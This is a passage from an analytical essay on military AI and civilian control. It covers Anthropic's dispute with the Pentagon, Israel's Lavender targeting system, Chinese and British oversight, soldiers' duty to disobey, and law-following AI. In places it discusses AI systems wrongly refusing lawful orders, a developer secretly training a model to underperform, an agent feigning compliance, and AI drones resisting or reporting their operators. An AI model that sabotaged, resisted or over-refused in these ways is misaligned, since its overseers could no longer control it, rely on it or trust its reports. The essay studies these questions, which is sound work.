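4. So elected officials should set the limits, within the law, and the developer should not.

The first premise is close to the definition of civilian control, and the third is true. Anthropic's directors have no more of a mandate than Palantir's engineers, and they could abandon both restrictions at any time, as Google abandoned its principles.

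A rule that lets developers restrict military use whenever their conscience requires would apply to every developer, including those whose restrictions supporters of Anthropic's would hate. For example, a developer with large investments in China could train its model to refuse any help in defending Taiwan. Elon Musk has already exercised this kind of private discretion in a war, when he declined to provide Starlink for a Ukrainian attack in Crimea.

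The second premise is weaker. A company that won't supply a model for autonomous weapons hasn't decided whether the country will have them. Anthropic's refusal left that decision with Hegseth, who told Amodei that he had many other vendors to choose from, and three of them took the work. The premise would be true if every capable developer refused, or if one were so far ahead that nobody could replace it. The military's dependence on a model it already uses also gives the premise some support, since the Pentagon needed up to six months to remove Claude.

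"Elected officials" also includes members of Congress. No statute required Hegseth to demand "any lawful use". The Senate committee's draft defence bill would ban the use of AI to monitor or profile individuals in the United States. If that became law, much of what Anthropic refused to do would become unlawful, so the "any lawful use" clause would no longer cover it.

The government also has a practical argument that doesn't depend on who was elected. A commander needs to know that a tool will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, stresses the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful military uses. Katsas worried that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage". Suppose a model wrongly refuses one request in a thousand, and an air-defence headquarters sends it 5,000 requests during an attack. The chance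 of at least one wrong refusal is more than 99%, and that refusal might come when a missile is seconds away.

This is a good reason to measure how often a model refuses before relying on it, and to keep it out of any job where a refusal would be fatal. It is a weaker reason to demand the clause. A contract changes what the Pentagon may do with a model but not how the model behaves, and even a model with no deliberate restrictions will refuse some requests by mistake. A commander can plan around a limit that the developer has disclosed. Hidden limits are more dangerous, and the Pentagon needs to test for them whatever the contract's terms.

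### The case for letting a developer refuse

The opposing argument starts from the ordinary freedom of a seller:

1. A company may normally decline to sell, or offer terms that the buyer can reject.
2. Some harmful uses of AI are lawful only because legislators did not foresee them.
3. A developer often learns what its model can do, and where it fails, before legislators do.
4. So a developer may refuse to supply a model for those uses, at least until legislators have decided about them.

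The first premise has exceptions in wartime. In 1952 Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. The Defense Production Act gives presidents some of that authority, such as the power to put military orders ahead of civilian ones. Whether the Act could force a company to retrain a model is untested. Retraining Claude to do something its developer thinks it can't do safely would be a more unusual demand than filling the Army's steel orders first.

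The second premise is strongest on surveillance. Profiling Americans in bulk from purchased data might break no clear law, mainly because legislators assumed that nobody could afford it. The premise is weaker on weapons, because the law of war already governs every attack and the Pentagon has a review process for autonomous weapons, even if the secretary can waive or rewrite much of that process. Amodei based his objection to weapons on the third premise instead, because he thought Claude would make too many mistakes.

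Developers know more about such mistakes than anyone else, at least until the customer runs its own tests. But Amodei faces the same difficulty as the general who thought a new system unsafe, because knowing how often a model fails does not settle how many failures are acceptable. A developer may also have commercial reasons to sound cautious, since a reputation for safety attracts customers and staff.

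The conclusion is also temporary. If Congress debated bulk profiling and openly allowed it with safeguards, Anthropic could no longer say that the law had failed to keep up. It could still decline to take part, but only on the first premise, that a seller may turn down work it dislikes.

A developer can decide what it will do itself without a mandate, but it would need one to decide what the government may do. Anthropic mostly kept to the first kind of decision, because it stated its limits in advance and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A developer that secretly trained a model to perform badly on military tasks would be like a general who invents technical problems to delay an order. The real-time exceptions that Michael described are a harder case, since a company that rules on requests during an operation comes close to taking part in it.

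The same reasoning limits the government. If Anthropic may decline, the Pentagon may buy from someone else, and Lin said so plainly. Hegseth went much further by trying to cut the company off from everyone who does business with the military. The best defence of the narrower designation is that Claude can reach the Pentagon inside other companies' products, so ending one contract wouldn't remove it. Lin replied that Michael's assessment had not mentioned this problem and that ordinary procurement rules appear to deal with it.

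All of this depends on the Pentagon having another developer to buy from. With several developers at about the same level, the Pentagon loses some quality and a few months of work when one company refuses. If a single developer were years ahead, its refusal would in effect set national policy, and Michael's complaint about private companies in the chain of command would be much closer to the truth.

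## Military AI and civilian control in China, Israel and Britain

American law allowed Anthropic to refuse the Pentagon's terms and then sue. A Chinese developer has much less room to refuse because, as the study group at the Belfer Center notes, Chinese law compels companies to cooperate with the state's security organs on request. If courts, elections and legislatures affect which AI systems armed forces deploy or how tightly they limit them, countries with different institutions should deploy different systems or limit them differently. China, Israel and Britain make a useful comparison because they differ in who commands the armed forces and who oversees them.

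### China: an army that belongs to a party

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) serves the Chinese Communist Party. The party's Central Military Commission commands the PLA, and the party's leader, Xi Jinping, chairs the commission. Xi is a politician, so China has civilian control in the narrow sense, but voters can't remove him.

Party control reaches down to the company, a unit of about 100 soldiers. A US Army paper, T2COM's *PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (2025), explains that a political officer keeps each unit loyal to the party and shares responsibility for command with the regular commander.

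The China analyst Larry Wortzel told The Washington Times (2025) that this dual command may hinder rapid decisions with AI. If analysts need an hour to find a target and the two officers need 20 minutes to agree on it, software that cuts the analysis to one minute shortens the whole process from 80 minutes to 21. Better software can't shorten the officers' 20 minutes. The party could save that time by trusting one officer alone or by letting the software decide more. *The PLA and Mission Command* finds that Chinese soldiers must increasingly follow central orders and depend on automated decision-making, which makes them more vulnerable to cyberattack.

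Xi has meanwhile removed most of his senior commanders. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the commission, and Liu Zhenli, who ran the department that plans operations. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, reports that by August only two of the commission's seven members remained: Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field.

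Some analysts think this distrust makes AI more attractive to Xi. Lim cites a *Foreign Affairs* article by Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, who suggest that China's leaders may want decision-support systems to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. NBR's *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* adds that if corruption persists among senior officers, the leadership could seek AI-enabled command to bypass those who are disloyal.

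The PLA is trying to buy such systems. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* examines thousands of requests that the PLA made to suppliers in 2023 and 2024, and finds that the PLA wanted decision-support systems and software to combine data from many sources. The requests don't show which systems the suppliers delivered or how well they work.

Writers in the Chinese army's official newspaper, the *PLA Daily*, insist that AI can't replace commanders. Lim searched more than 145,000 of its articles by keyword. The number that explicitly left the final decision to a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, but the number linking AI to command also roughly tripled. The Central Military Commission controls what the newspaper prints, so Lim treats the articles as evidence of the official position, not of officers' private views.

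Whether AI would strengthen Xi's control depends largely on where its data comes from. Feaver's reasoning about obedience applies, with Xi as the principal. Suppose a brigade commander would lose 30 points by admitting that half his vehicles don't run. If he claims that they all run, he loses 60 if inspectors catch him, and they catch one such lie in three. He loses only 20 on average by lying, so he lies. If a purge doubles both penalties, he still lies, because he would lose 60 by telling the truth and 40 on average by lying. He will tell the truth only if inspectors catch more than half of the lies.

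AI could help with that. Sensors in the vehicles could record which engines had started that week, and software could compare the records with the commander's report. But a decision-support system trained on his reports would pass his lie on to Xi and make it look more authoritative. Lim similarly argues that systems that use mainly sensor data, such as those that track submarines, are much less vulnerable to false reporting than systems that use reports on readiness, supplies and personnel. Xi would need systems that use such reports to make up for the commanders he has removed.

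AI may therefore help Xi check on his officers but not assess whether his army could take Taiwan. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) warns of false confidence and compares it to Russia's miscalculations before invading Ukraine.

Chinese leaders know that officers lie, and disciplinary rules from the end of 2025 warn against "fabricated training results". The *PLA Daily* has published about 340 articles on AI and the quality of its data since 2018. Lim found none that linked bad data to officers' fear of the purges, perhaps because nobody could print such an article. The newspaper also publishes warnings about the software itself. According to the South China Morning Post, one cautioned that AI models that flatter their users could confirm choices commanders have already made.

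### Israel: the Lavender system

Israeli law places the army under the elected government, and the chief of staff answers to the defence minister. The best-documented AI system in Israel's recent wars is Lavender, which intelligence officers used in Gaza after Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023 and killed about 1,200 people.

*Lavender* (Abraham, 2024) draws on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. They said the Lavender program learned the characteristics of known militants and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target, and at its peak the program marked 37,000 people. Other software alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home, and the air force then bombed the house, usually at night.

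In its reply to the Guardian, which had received Abraham's findings before publication, the IDF (Israel Defense Forces) denied that it used AI to identify militants. A larger investigation followed in December 2024, when reporters from the New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and reviewed dozens of military records. Kingsley (2024), in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, supports some of Abraham's claims and qualifies others:

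| | Abraham | Kingsley | IDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A program that scores people | A database of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses | A database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people to attack |
| Human review | About 20 seconds per target, to check that he was male | Varied between units | Analysts must verify every target independently |
| Errors | About 10% of the people marked | Some databases held outdated information | No figure |
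| Civilian deaths allowed per low-ranking militant | Up to 15 or 20 | Up to 20 | Commanders judge each strike separately |

The limit of 20 civilians has the strongest evidence, because the Times checked the military orders with officers who knew them. An order issued by the military leadership at 1 p.m. on 7 October let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, the limit had often been zero, sometimes five and rarely ten or more.

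The evidence for the 20-second figure is weaker, because it comes from one senior officer describing his own work. The figure may be accurate for his unit but not for others, since some officers told Kingsley that they confirmed a man as a target only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing.

Intelligence staff arrived at the 10% error rate by checking a random sample of several hundred names. At that rate, the program wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on its list, though the army did not bomb everyone on it. If the sample had 300 names, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 2,400 to 5,000. The senior officer also said that on days with too few targets, his unit attacked people with lower scores. The program's identifications of these people were less certain, so its error rate on those days was probably above 10%. Checking that the target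 was male did not protect a man whom the program had marked by mistake.

The army's denial and the officers' accounts could both be partly true, because the IDF described what its directives require while the officers described what they did. Three officers told Kingsley that in some units, a listing in Lavender was enough to confirm that a man was a militant. The army replied that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. Whether anyone checked Lavender's entries before a strike matters more than whether it counts as AI or as a database.

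It is also hard to say how many deaths to attribute to AI. Some people familiar with the army's practices told the Washington Post, in a report republished by the NZ Herald, that automation made it possible to accept more civilian casualties because it produced so many targets so quickly. But the order allowing 20 deaths came on the first day of the war, about two weeks before the army, by Abraham's account, approved Lavender's lists for general use. Software then helped commanders find enough targets to use the relaxed limit on a large scale.

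Some of the errors Kingsley describes came from much simpler methods. Officers often estimated how many people were in a building by assuming that its residents had fled at the same rate as the rest of the neighbourhood, which they judged from mobile phone use. On 16 November 2023 the air force hit a house in a largely empty district. According to two survivors, 52 people were sheltering inside and at least 42 died.

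Neither Abraham nor Kingsley identifies a civilian body that approved Lavender or the limit of 20 civilians. Kingsley attributes the orders to the military leadership. Strikes that endangered more than 100 civilians needed approval from senior generals or, sometimes, from political leaders. Officers of much lower rank made some decisions. One told Abraham that he had added about 1,200 people to the system that tracked targets to their homes "totally of my own accord".

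Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu pressed for more strikes. Ynet's *How ceasefire talks and coalition politics shaped Israel’s war strategy* reports that when officers told him on the first day that they had hit 1,000 targets, he answered, "1,000? I want 5,000." Demanding speed is different from deciding how many civilians an officer may kill to reach one low-ranking fighter. That decision involves a moral judgement that military expertise can't settle, so ministers should have made it openly or at least reviewed it. They may have made or reviewed it in secret, but the published accounts don't show it.

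Israel's Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that the army needs reliable information before a targeted killing and must investigate independently afterwards. Kingsley found that the army rarely tried to count the civilian dead, even when it reviewed a strike. By the end of 2024, the army had dismissed only two officers over the air campaign, both for a drone strike that killed foreign aid workers, and prosecutors had charged no one.

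### Britain: ministers answer and Parliament asks

The British defence secretary answers to Parliament for what the armed forces do, but the government doesn't need a new law to buy a weapon or go to war. In 2013 David Cameron asked the House of Commons to support air strikes on Syria, lost by 285 votes to 272 and called them off. In 2018 Theresa May ordered strikes on Syria without asking the Commons first. The Commons can stop an operation if the prime minister consults it, or if MPs are willing to bring down the government.

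The most thorough parliamentary scrutiny of military AI has come from the House of Lords, Britain's unelected upper chamber, which set up a committee on AI in weapon systems in January 2023. In its December report, *Proceed with Caution*, the committee told ministers to seek "democratic endorsement" for autonomous weapons and to give Parliament a larger role in decisions about them, according to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*. The committee also demanded human control at every stage from design to deployment, according to *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) by the campaign group Drone Wars UK. Its chair, Lord Lisvane, told Army Technology that decisions about nuclear weapons should not be left to AI because of the risk of escalation.

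The report by the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee contained 36 conclusions and recommendations, and the government replied formally in February 2024 (UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*). Ministers argued that they were already cautious. Critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI* thought the reply merely confirmed a course the government had already chosen.

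The Lords debated the report on 19 April 2024, on a motion to "take note" of it, which committed the government to nothing. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024) records the defence minister, the Earl of Minto, saying that the government agreed with the advice to proceed with caution. It was easier for ministers to agree with that advice, which was the report's title, than to promise Parliament a vote on a particular autonomous weapon.

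The Ministry of Defence issued a directive on "dependable" AI in November 2024, setting internal rules for developing and using it. In its June 2025 defence review, the Labour government elected that July promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to connect sensors with weapons. The web would perform some of the same functions as Maven, and it is the kind of programme on which the Lords had wanted Parliament to have more say. The Lords committee can't examine it because the House sets up such committees for a single inquiry, and this one no longer exists. The permanent Commons Defence Committee can question ministers about the programme but can't halt it.

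### Who authorized, who could see and who could stop

| | China | Israel | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorized | Xi and the party's military commission | The military leadership set the rules, and politicians approved some individual strikes | Ministers |
| Who could see | Party inspectors and political officers | Officers and military lawyers, ministers if they asked, and journalists through leaks | Ministers and officials, and Parliament when they disclose something |
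| Who could stop | Xi | The government or the military leadership, and in principle the Supreme Court | Ministers, or the Commons by withdrawing its confidence or refusing money |

In all three countries, those in charge could adopt a particular AI system without the legislature's consent. The countries differed more in what outsiders could find out and what happened when they did. British ministers had to reply to the House of Lords in public. Israeli officers could describe Lavender to a journalist and an Israeli magazine could publish their accounts, whereas a Chinese officer who spoke to a journalist about such a system would probably go to prison.

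Publicity sometimes changed what the armed forces could use. For example, press reports led Microsoft to cut off services to Unit 8200. The effect of publicity on Israel's bombing rules is harder to judge. From 5 November 2023, officers needed special permission to risk more than ten civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat. Kingsley writes that the change came amid a global outcry, but the army was also beginning to conserve ammunition.

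The British evidence is weaker still. The Lords inquiry made ministers explain their policy, but neither their reply nor the debate shows that they cancelled or changed a weapon because of the inquiry.

### Do autocracies adopt military AI faster or with fewer limits?

Xi Jinping doesn't have to persuade voters, negotiate with a developer over usage restrictions or defend a contract before a judge who might rule against him. The Belfer Center's study group thinks China's policy of merging civilian and military technology could bring new research into the armed forces efficiently. It also notes that the United States and Britain have formal principles for military AI, while China has offered only general commitments, such as a 2022 paper at the United Nations on safety and control.

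But an autocrat also has reasons to hold back on military AI. Xi may not trust the officers who would run the systems, and they may be afraid to give him accurate data. Dual command slows decisions, and a general who depends on the party's favour may not want to be the first to test a system that could fail publicly.

The public record doesn't show that China has adopted military AI faster than the United States or Israel. The United States has more than 100,000 people using Maven and has used it in a war. Israel first used a targeting program of this kind in Gaza in May 2021, according to a lecture by one of its commanders that Abraham obtained. The evidence on China consists mostly of purchase requests and newspaper articles. But China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has had less opportunity to show what it would do.

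Written limits also don't reliably show what a military does in practice. The IDF required analysts to verify each target, but according to several officers, some units ignored the rule. China could keep a commander in charge of every strike without publishing any principles, or let software choose the targets despite publishing assurances about human commanders.

Comparing Israel before and after Hamas's attack is more informative here than comparing it with China. Israel had the same government, courts, army and technology on 6 and 7 October 2023, yet within hours of the attack its commanders had raised the number of civilians an officer could routinely put at risk. Fear of an enemy can explain that change, but the type of regime can't, since it stayed the same. Britain has not faced a comparable attack, which may account for its caution as much as parliamentary oversight does.

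Three countries are too few to separate the effects of regime type from those of war. China is an autocracy at peace, Britain is a democracy at peace, and Israel is a democracy that was at war. Russia would add the missing case, an autocracy at war. Its V2U drone, which can reportedly attack without an operator, suggests that such a state may accept few limits. But one drone is weak evidence, and Ukraine, a democracy fighting the same war, also has strong reasons to automate its weapons.

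The evidence is also biased against democracies, and studying more countries wouldn't correct this. Soldiers in democracies can talk to reporters, so outsiders learn about a 20-second check or a limit of 20 civilian deaths. If the PLA had a similar system with a five-second check, the *PLA Daily* would not report it. A fair test would compare when democracies and autocracies facing similar threats first used the same kind of system, and how long their officers spent on each target. For China, researchers would probably have to wait for defectors or captured records.

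## Refusing orders: soldiers, officials and AI systems

Israeli officers told reporters that their units had barely checked some of Lavender's targets before bombing them. An officer who thinks an attack is unlawful can also refuse to carry it out. American soldiers must refuse orders that are plainly criminal, but this duty covers fewer orders than people often suppose. A soldier who refuses a lawful order, mistakenly thinking it unlawful, can go to prison.

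### The duty to disobey

The Nuremberg tribunal, which tried Nazi leaders after the Second World War, rejected the defence that they had only followed orders. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, soldiers can't use that defence if the order was manifestly unlawful, and orders to commit genocide always are. *Fulfilment of duty and unlawful orders* (Sergio, 2026) examines a similar test in Italian military law, which concerns manifestly criminal orders.

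The American Uniform Code of Military Justice makes it a crime to disobey a lawful order, and military courts presume that orders are lawful. A soldier who disobeys risks conviction and can't use conscience or religion as a defense, according to an article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law. The presumption doesn't apply to a "patently illegal order, such as one that directs the commission of a crime," according to the Manual for Courts-Martial, as quoted in the Concord Monitor.

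Another Lawfare article points out that no military text defines an unlawful order exactly, and that the code doesn't punish soldiers merely for obeying one. But a soldier who commits a crime on orders is guilty of that crime, and the orders are no defence if he knew they were unlawful or if "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. War on the Rocks argues that this rule spares soldiers from making fine legal distinctions in combat.

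The law also makes obedience the safer choice when a soldier is unsure whether an order is lawful. He usually has a defence if he obeys a doubtful order that a court later finds unlawful, but usually has none if he refuses one that the court finds lawful. In wartime, the maximum penalty for wilfully disobeying a superior officer is death. Michael New, an Army medic, refused in 1995 to wear United Nations insignia on a peacekeeping mission because he believed the order was illegal. The military judge ruled it lawful, and New received a bad-conduct discharge.

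The Orders Project (2025) puts service members with such doubts in touch with lawyers. It expects questions especially during political transitions and when troops operate inside the United States. This can help a soldier who is due to deploy to an American city in a week, but there is no time to consult a lawyer when the decision must be made in seconds.

The duty to disobey would also prevent few of the harms described so far. Nothing in the published facts suggests that the order to strike the building in Minab looked criminal to the people who carried it out. The Israeli order that let officers risk 20 civilian lives in a strike is a harder case, because the legality of such a strike depends on what the army expects to gain from it, which a junior officer may not know.

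Civilian officials risk less than soldiers do by refusing an order. Federal law protects most civil servants from reprisal if they refuse an order that would require them to break the law, and they can resign. But someone else may then carry out the order. In October 1973 Richard Nixon told his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson refused and resigned, his deputy refused too, and the next official in line, Robert Bork, dismissed the prosecutor that evening.

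### My Lai

On 16 March 1968 an American infantry company entered the Vietnamese village of My Lai, expecting to find enemy fighters. The soldiers found mostly old men, women and children, and killed between 175 and 500 people, according to Probasco and Jang (2025), in *Military AI*. The men involved made very different choices:

| | What he did | What happened to him |
|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant William Calley, platoon leader | Ordered his men to shoot villagers and shot some himself | A court-martial convicted him of murdering at least 22 people and gave him a life sentence; he served about three and a half years, mostly under house arrest |
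| Private Paul Meadlo | Obeyed Calley and fired on captives | Testified under immunity |
| Robert Maples, machine gunner | Refused Calley's order to fire | No punishment |
| Captain Ernest Medina, company commander | Led the company, but denied ordering the murder of civilians | A court-martial acquitted him |
| Warrant Officer Hugh Thompson, helicopter pilot | Confronted Calley, rescued villagers and reported the killing | The Army gave him the Soldier's Medal in 1998 |

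Calley testified that Medina had ordered him to kill everyone in the village. The judge told the jury that such an order would have been illegal, so the order could excuse Calley only if he hadn't known it was illegal and an ordinary person wouldn't have known either.

An appeals court upheld Calley's conviction in 1973. Chief Judge William Darden, dissenting in *United States v. Calley*, thought this standard too strict for combat. He objected that it allowed courts to punish people severely when their training had inclined them to obey, and to convict people who had less than ordinary understanding. His objection is reasonable for a frightened recruit given an ambiguous order, but much less persuasive for shooting infants, which Maples and others with similar training refused to do.

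Thompson landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers, and told his crew to shoot the Americans if they fired on him or the people he was rescuing. He also reported what he had seen, and his superiors ordered the company to stop. But the Army covered up the massacre for a year, until a former soldier, Ronald Ridenhour, wrote to members of Congress about it. The Army eventually charged about two dozen men over the killings and the cover-up, but convicted only Calley.

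### Command responsibility

Medina was on trial partly for what his men had done. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of crimes he never ordered if he had effective control over the people who committed them, knew or had reason to know about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

Courts have disagreed about how much a commander must know. In 1946 the United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for his troops' atrocities in the Philippines, although he said he had lost contact with many of them. At Captain Ernest Medina's 1971 court-martial over the My Lai massacre, the judge told the jury that it could convict him only if he had actually known that his men were killing civilians. If courts applied that standard to military AI, commanders could protect themselves by never asking how often their targeting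 software makes mistakes, whereas a "should have known" standard would give them a reason to ask.

The doctrine also doesn't fit software exactly, because it holds a superior responsible for a subordinate's crime, and a program can't commit a crime in the ordinary sense. Prosecutors would instead have to treat the system as a weapon and ask whether the commander used it unlawfully, as they would if he had fired artillery into a town.

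### Could an AI system kill unlawfully with nobody to blame?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. Neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can fully do so, he argued, so these machines create a gap in responsibility that older machines don't.

Robert Sparrow applied this idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers couldn't have predicted the attack, and the commander didn't choose the target. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that nobody could fairly be held responsible. He also held that an army may kill in war only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths, so he argued that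 armies shouldn't use such weapons.

The premise about prediction is true only of individual attacks. Suppose tests show that a drone mistakes one civilian truck in 500 for a tank, and a commander sends it where it will encounter 1,000 trucks. He can't know which trucks it will attack, but he should expect it to attack about two, and there is about an 86% chance that it will attack at least one. If he has no good military reason to run that risk, he is to blame for running it. If nobody has tested the drone, he is to blame for using it without knowing the risk.

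Sparrow could reply that this is unfair to a commander whose superiors ordered him to use the drone, but in that case much of the responsibility belongs to the superiors. In his strategy, Hegseth tells the Pentagon to field new models within 30 days and to accept "the risks of imperfect alignment", so he could hardly say later that nobody could have foreseen those risks.

Programmers can be to blame too, if they hide a known defect or exaggerate what a system can do. Annett and Giordano similarly hold designers responsible for the system's basic logic, commanders for the limits of its mission, and supervisors in the field for stopping it when it goes wrong. This division works only if supervisors have the time and means to stop the system.

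Sparrow's requirement that someone be to blame for every wrongful death is also too demanding. If a bomb's fin breaks despite careful manufacture and inspection, the bomb may hit a house through nobody's fault, but few people would conclude from this that armies may never use bombs.

The law still has a gap, because courts usually need to find a particular person who did something wrong. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prison warden who punishes a prisoner for disrespect by forging a doctor's note to stop his medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden for violating his rights, and the state will probably pay. If an AI system runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner can't sue it, because the law doesn't count it as a person. He also can't sue the medical staff, because the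 system deceived them, or the state, if it has immunity.

Legislators could close this gap by making the government pay compensation for harm its AI systems cause. They could also hold officials accountable without requiring proof of a crime. The US Navy often removes a captain whose ship runs aground, even if he was asleep at the time and is not charged with a crime. Officials who fielded a targeting system could likewise have to explain its mistakes and lose their posts over them.

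### Law-following AI

Blame and dismissal come after the harm, but O'Keefe and colleagues want to prevent some of that harm by designing AI agents that refuse to break the law, even when the people they work for tell them to. They call such agents "law-following AIs" and contrast them with "AI henchmen", which serve those people loyally and obey the law only when breaking it would be too risky.

In one scenario, set in 2032, a president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate her opponent. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. A human soldier would have a duty to refuse and might also fear prison, but an AI henchman would have no such duty or fear. If every agent obeys, the president also avoids the mass refusal that can stop a coup.

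*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) focuses mainly on AI agents in high-stakes positions, such as those that exercise government power. It proposes that the government verify that agents will obey the law before giving them such power. The armed forces already apply a similar rule to people, since they generally don't accept recruits with felony convictions.

O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to give priority to the central parts of constitutional and criminal law and to basic tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligently injuring someone. They leave open exactly which other laws to include, but they don't insist that agents obey every law. An agent that refused to carry out an urgent evacuation because the route broke a parking rule would be useless.

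It is harder to say whose interpretation of the law an agent should follow. If it relies on its own, it may act on an eccentric conclusion. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule, without counting on bribing the judge or getting a pardon. But judges seldom review military operations, so the agent may have no rulings to base its prediction on.

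The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel interprets the law for the executive branch, and its opinions normally bind other agencies. In 2002 it advised that the CIA could lawfully use waterboarding and other brutal methods on prisoners. The department withdrew the office's main opinion on torture two years later. An AI agent that deferred to the office would have helped with the interrogations, while one that followed its own reading of the statute against torture might have refused. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a law requiring such refusals would intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law, but they don't settle the question.

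They also accept that an agent might sometimes take a possibly illegal action, and think it should consult human lawyers in some cases. The military rule suggests that an agent could refuse manifestly unlawful orders by itself and send doubtful ones to a lawyer. It would then refuse to kill the president's opponent, but would not stop a campaign over a disagreement with the generals about proportionality.

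AI agents that follow the law could still do a good deal of harm. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. Such an agent might build profiles of ten million Americans from purchased data, because Congress hasn't clearly forbidden it.

### Refusing, reporting and resisting

O'Keefe and colleagues ask AI agents only to refuse, which is less than Thompson did at My Lai. Probasco and Jang imagine a drone in his place that could tell the soldiers they are facing civilians, report the soldiers to headquarters if they ignore it, or threaten to shoot them. They call a system that people can't disregard an "enforcer." They don't recommend building one, and wrote in 2025 that such a drone was not yet possible.

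An AI agent that refuses an order withholds only its own help. A commander can still give the job to a person, who must then decide whether to obey. Refusal therefore takes little power away from the people in charge, as long as the agent refuses openly rather than pretending to comply and doing the work badly.

Reporting an order takes more control away from commanders than refusing it does, and the effect depends on who receives the report. At My Lai, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson's report to his superiors stopped the killing, but the same chain of command later covered it up. An AI system could therefore report to the inspector general as well as to its commanders. Reporting to a journalist or the developer would be much more dangerous, because a system that misread an operation could expose secret plans within seconds.

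Active resistance is the hardest form of refusal to justify for a machine. Hugh Thompson was right to threaten William Calley's men at My Lai, but he could see the bodies and talk to Calley, and he was risking his own life. A drone that resisted in this way could mistake armed fighters for civilians and kill the soldiers it was supposed to help. Anyone who hacked it or secretly changed its instructions would also control a weapon that its own side couldn't overrule.

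### How models behave in tests

Refusal is useful only if a model can recognise an unlawful order. Two recent experiments tested whether models keep to the law of war in simulated military decisions, a closely related skill.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested versions of GPT, Gemini and Llama in 90 simulated crises set in three regions. All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. This suggests that a model may plan an unlawful attack even when nobody has asked for one. The experiment did not test how models respond to a criminal order.

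*WARBENCH* (2026) tested newer models on 136 military scenarios and scored how well they complied with the law of war. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.0% while refusing 8.1% of requests. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta that can run on a phone, scored 31.0%. Across the models, the refusal rate was a poor guide to compliance, so a buyer can't use it to judge how well a model understands the law.

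The small model's low score matters because, when an enemy jams a drone's radio link, the drone must rely on software it can carry. With models like these, its legal judgement would be worst when no person could correct it.

A more demanding test would break one unlawful order into parts. In the assassination scenario, one agent could look up the candidate's route, another could search the bus's software for flaws, and a third could test a remote steering command. Each task might look lawful by itself. A soldier who doesn't know what his work is for can't tell that he should refuse it, and neither can an AI agent.

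### Is a refusal by software an unelected veto?

Even a model with perfect knowledge of the law might lack the facts needed to apply it. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports on a meeting of more than 40 scholars at Cambridge, which included a session on the law of war. That law forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm compared with the expected military advantage, but nobody has a formula for weighing the two. A weapon with permissive standards would kill civilians needlessly, while an overcautious one might refuse to fire at a lawful target and leave friendly troops undefended.

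Wrongful refusals could also greatly outnumber correct ones. Suppose an AI system receives 100,000 orders, of which ten are unlawful. It refuses nine of those ten, and wrongly refuses one in every thousand lawful orders. It will refuse about 109 orders, only nine of them correctly. Military lawyers could review that many over several months of planning, but they wouldn't have time to review even one while a missile was approaching. Commanders should therefore settle the legal limits of an air-defence system before they switch it on.

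An AI agent that refuses an order to murder someone is carrying out a decision of elected representatives, because Congress makes the law against murder. The objection that such refusals give software a veto over elected leaders is therefore partly mistaken, and these refusals have a better claim to legitimacy than ones based on a developer's private values. Captains of American warships have had to obey Congress over the president since 1804, when the Supreme Court held a captain liable for seizing a ship on presidential orders that went beyond what a statute allowed.

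But someone still has to train the agent to read the law in a particular way. The workshop's participants asked, for example, whether the agent should follow a statute's literal words or its purpose. If Anthropic or OpenAI makes that choice alone, the developer's values will still influence how the agent interprets the law. Congress could instead set the main rules and have a public body test whether models follow them.

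Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes. Soldiers may differ in how they read the law, but if a model misreads it, thousands of copies may refuse the same lawful order at once. O'Keefe and colleagues see a related danger in letting a single judge change how every law-following agent behaves, and they suggest giving such cases to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country.

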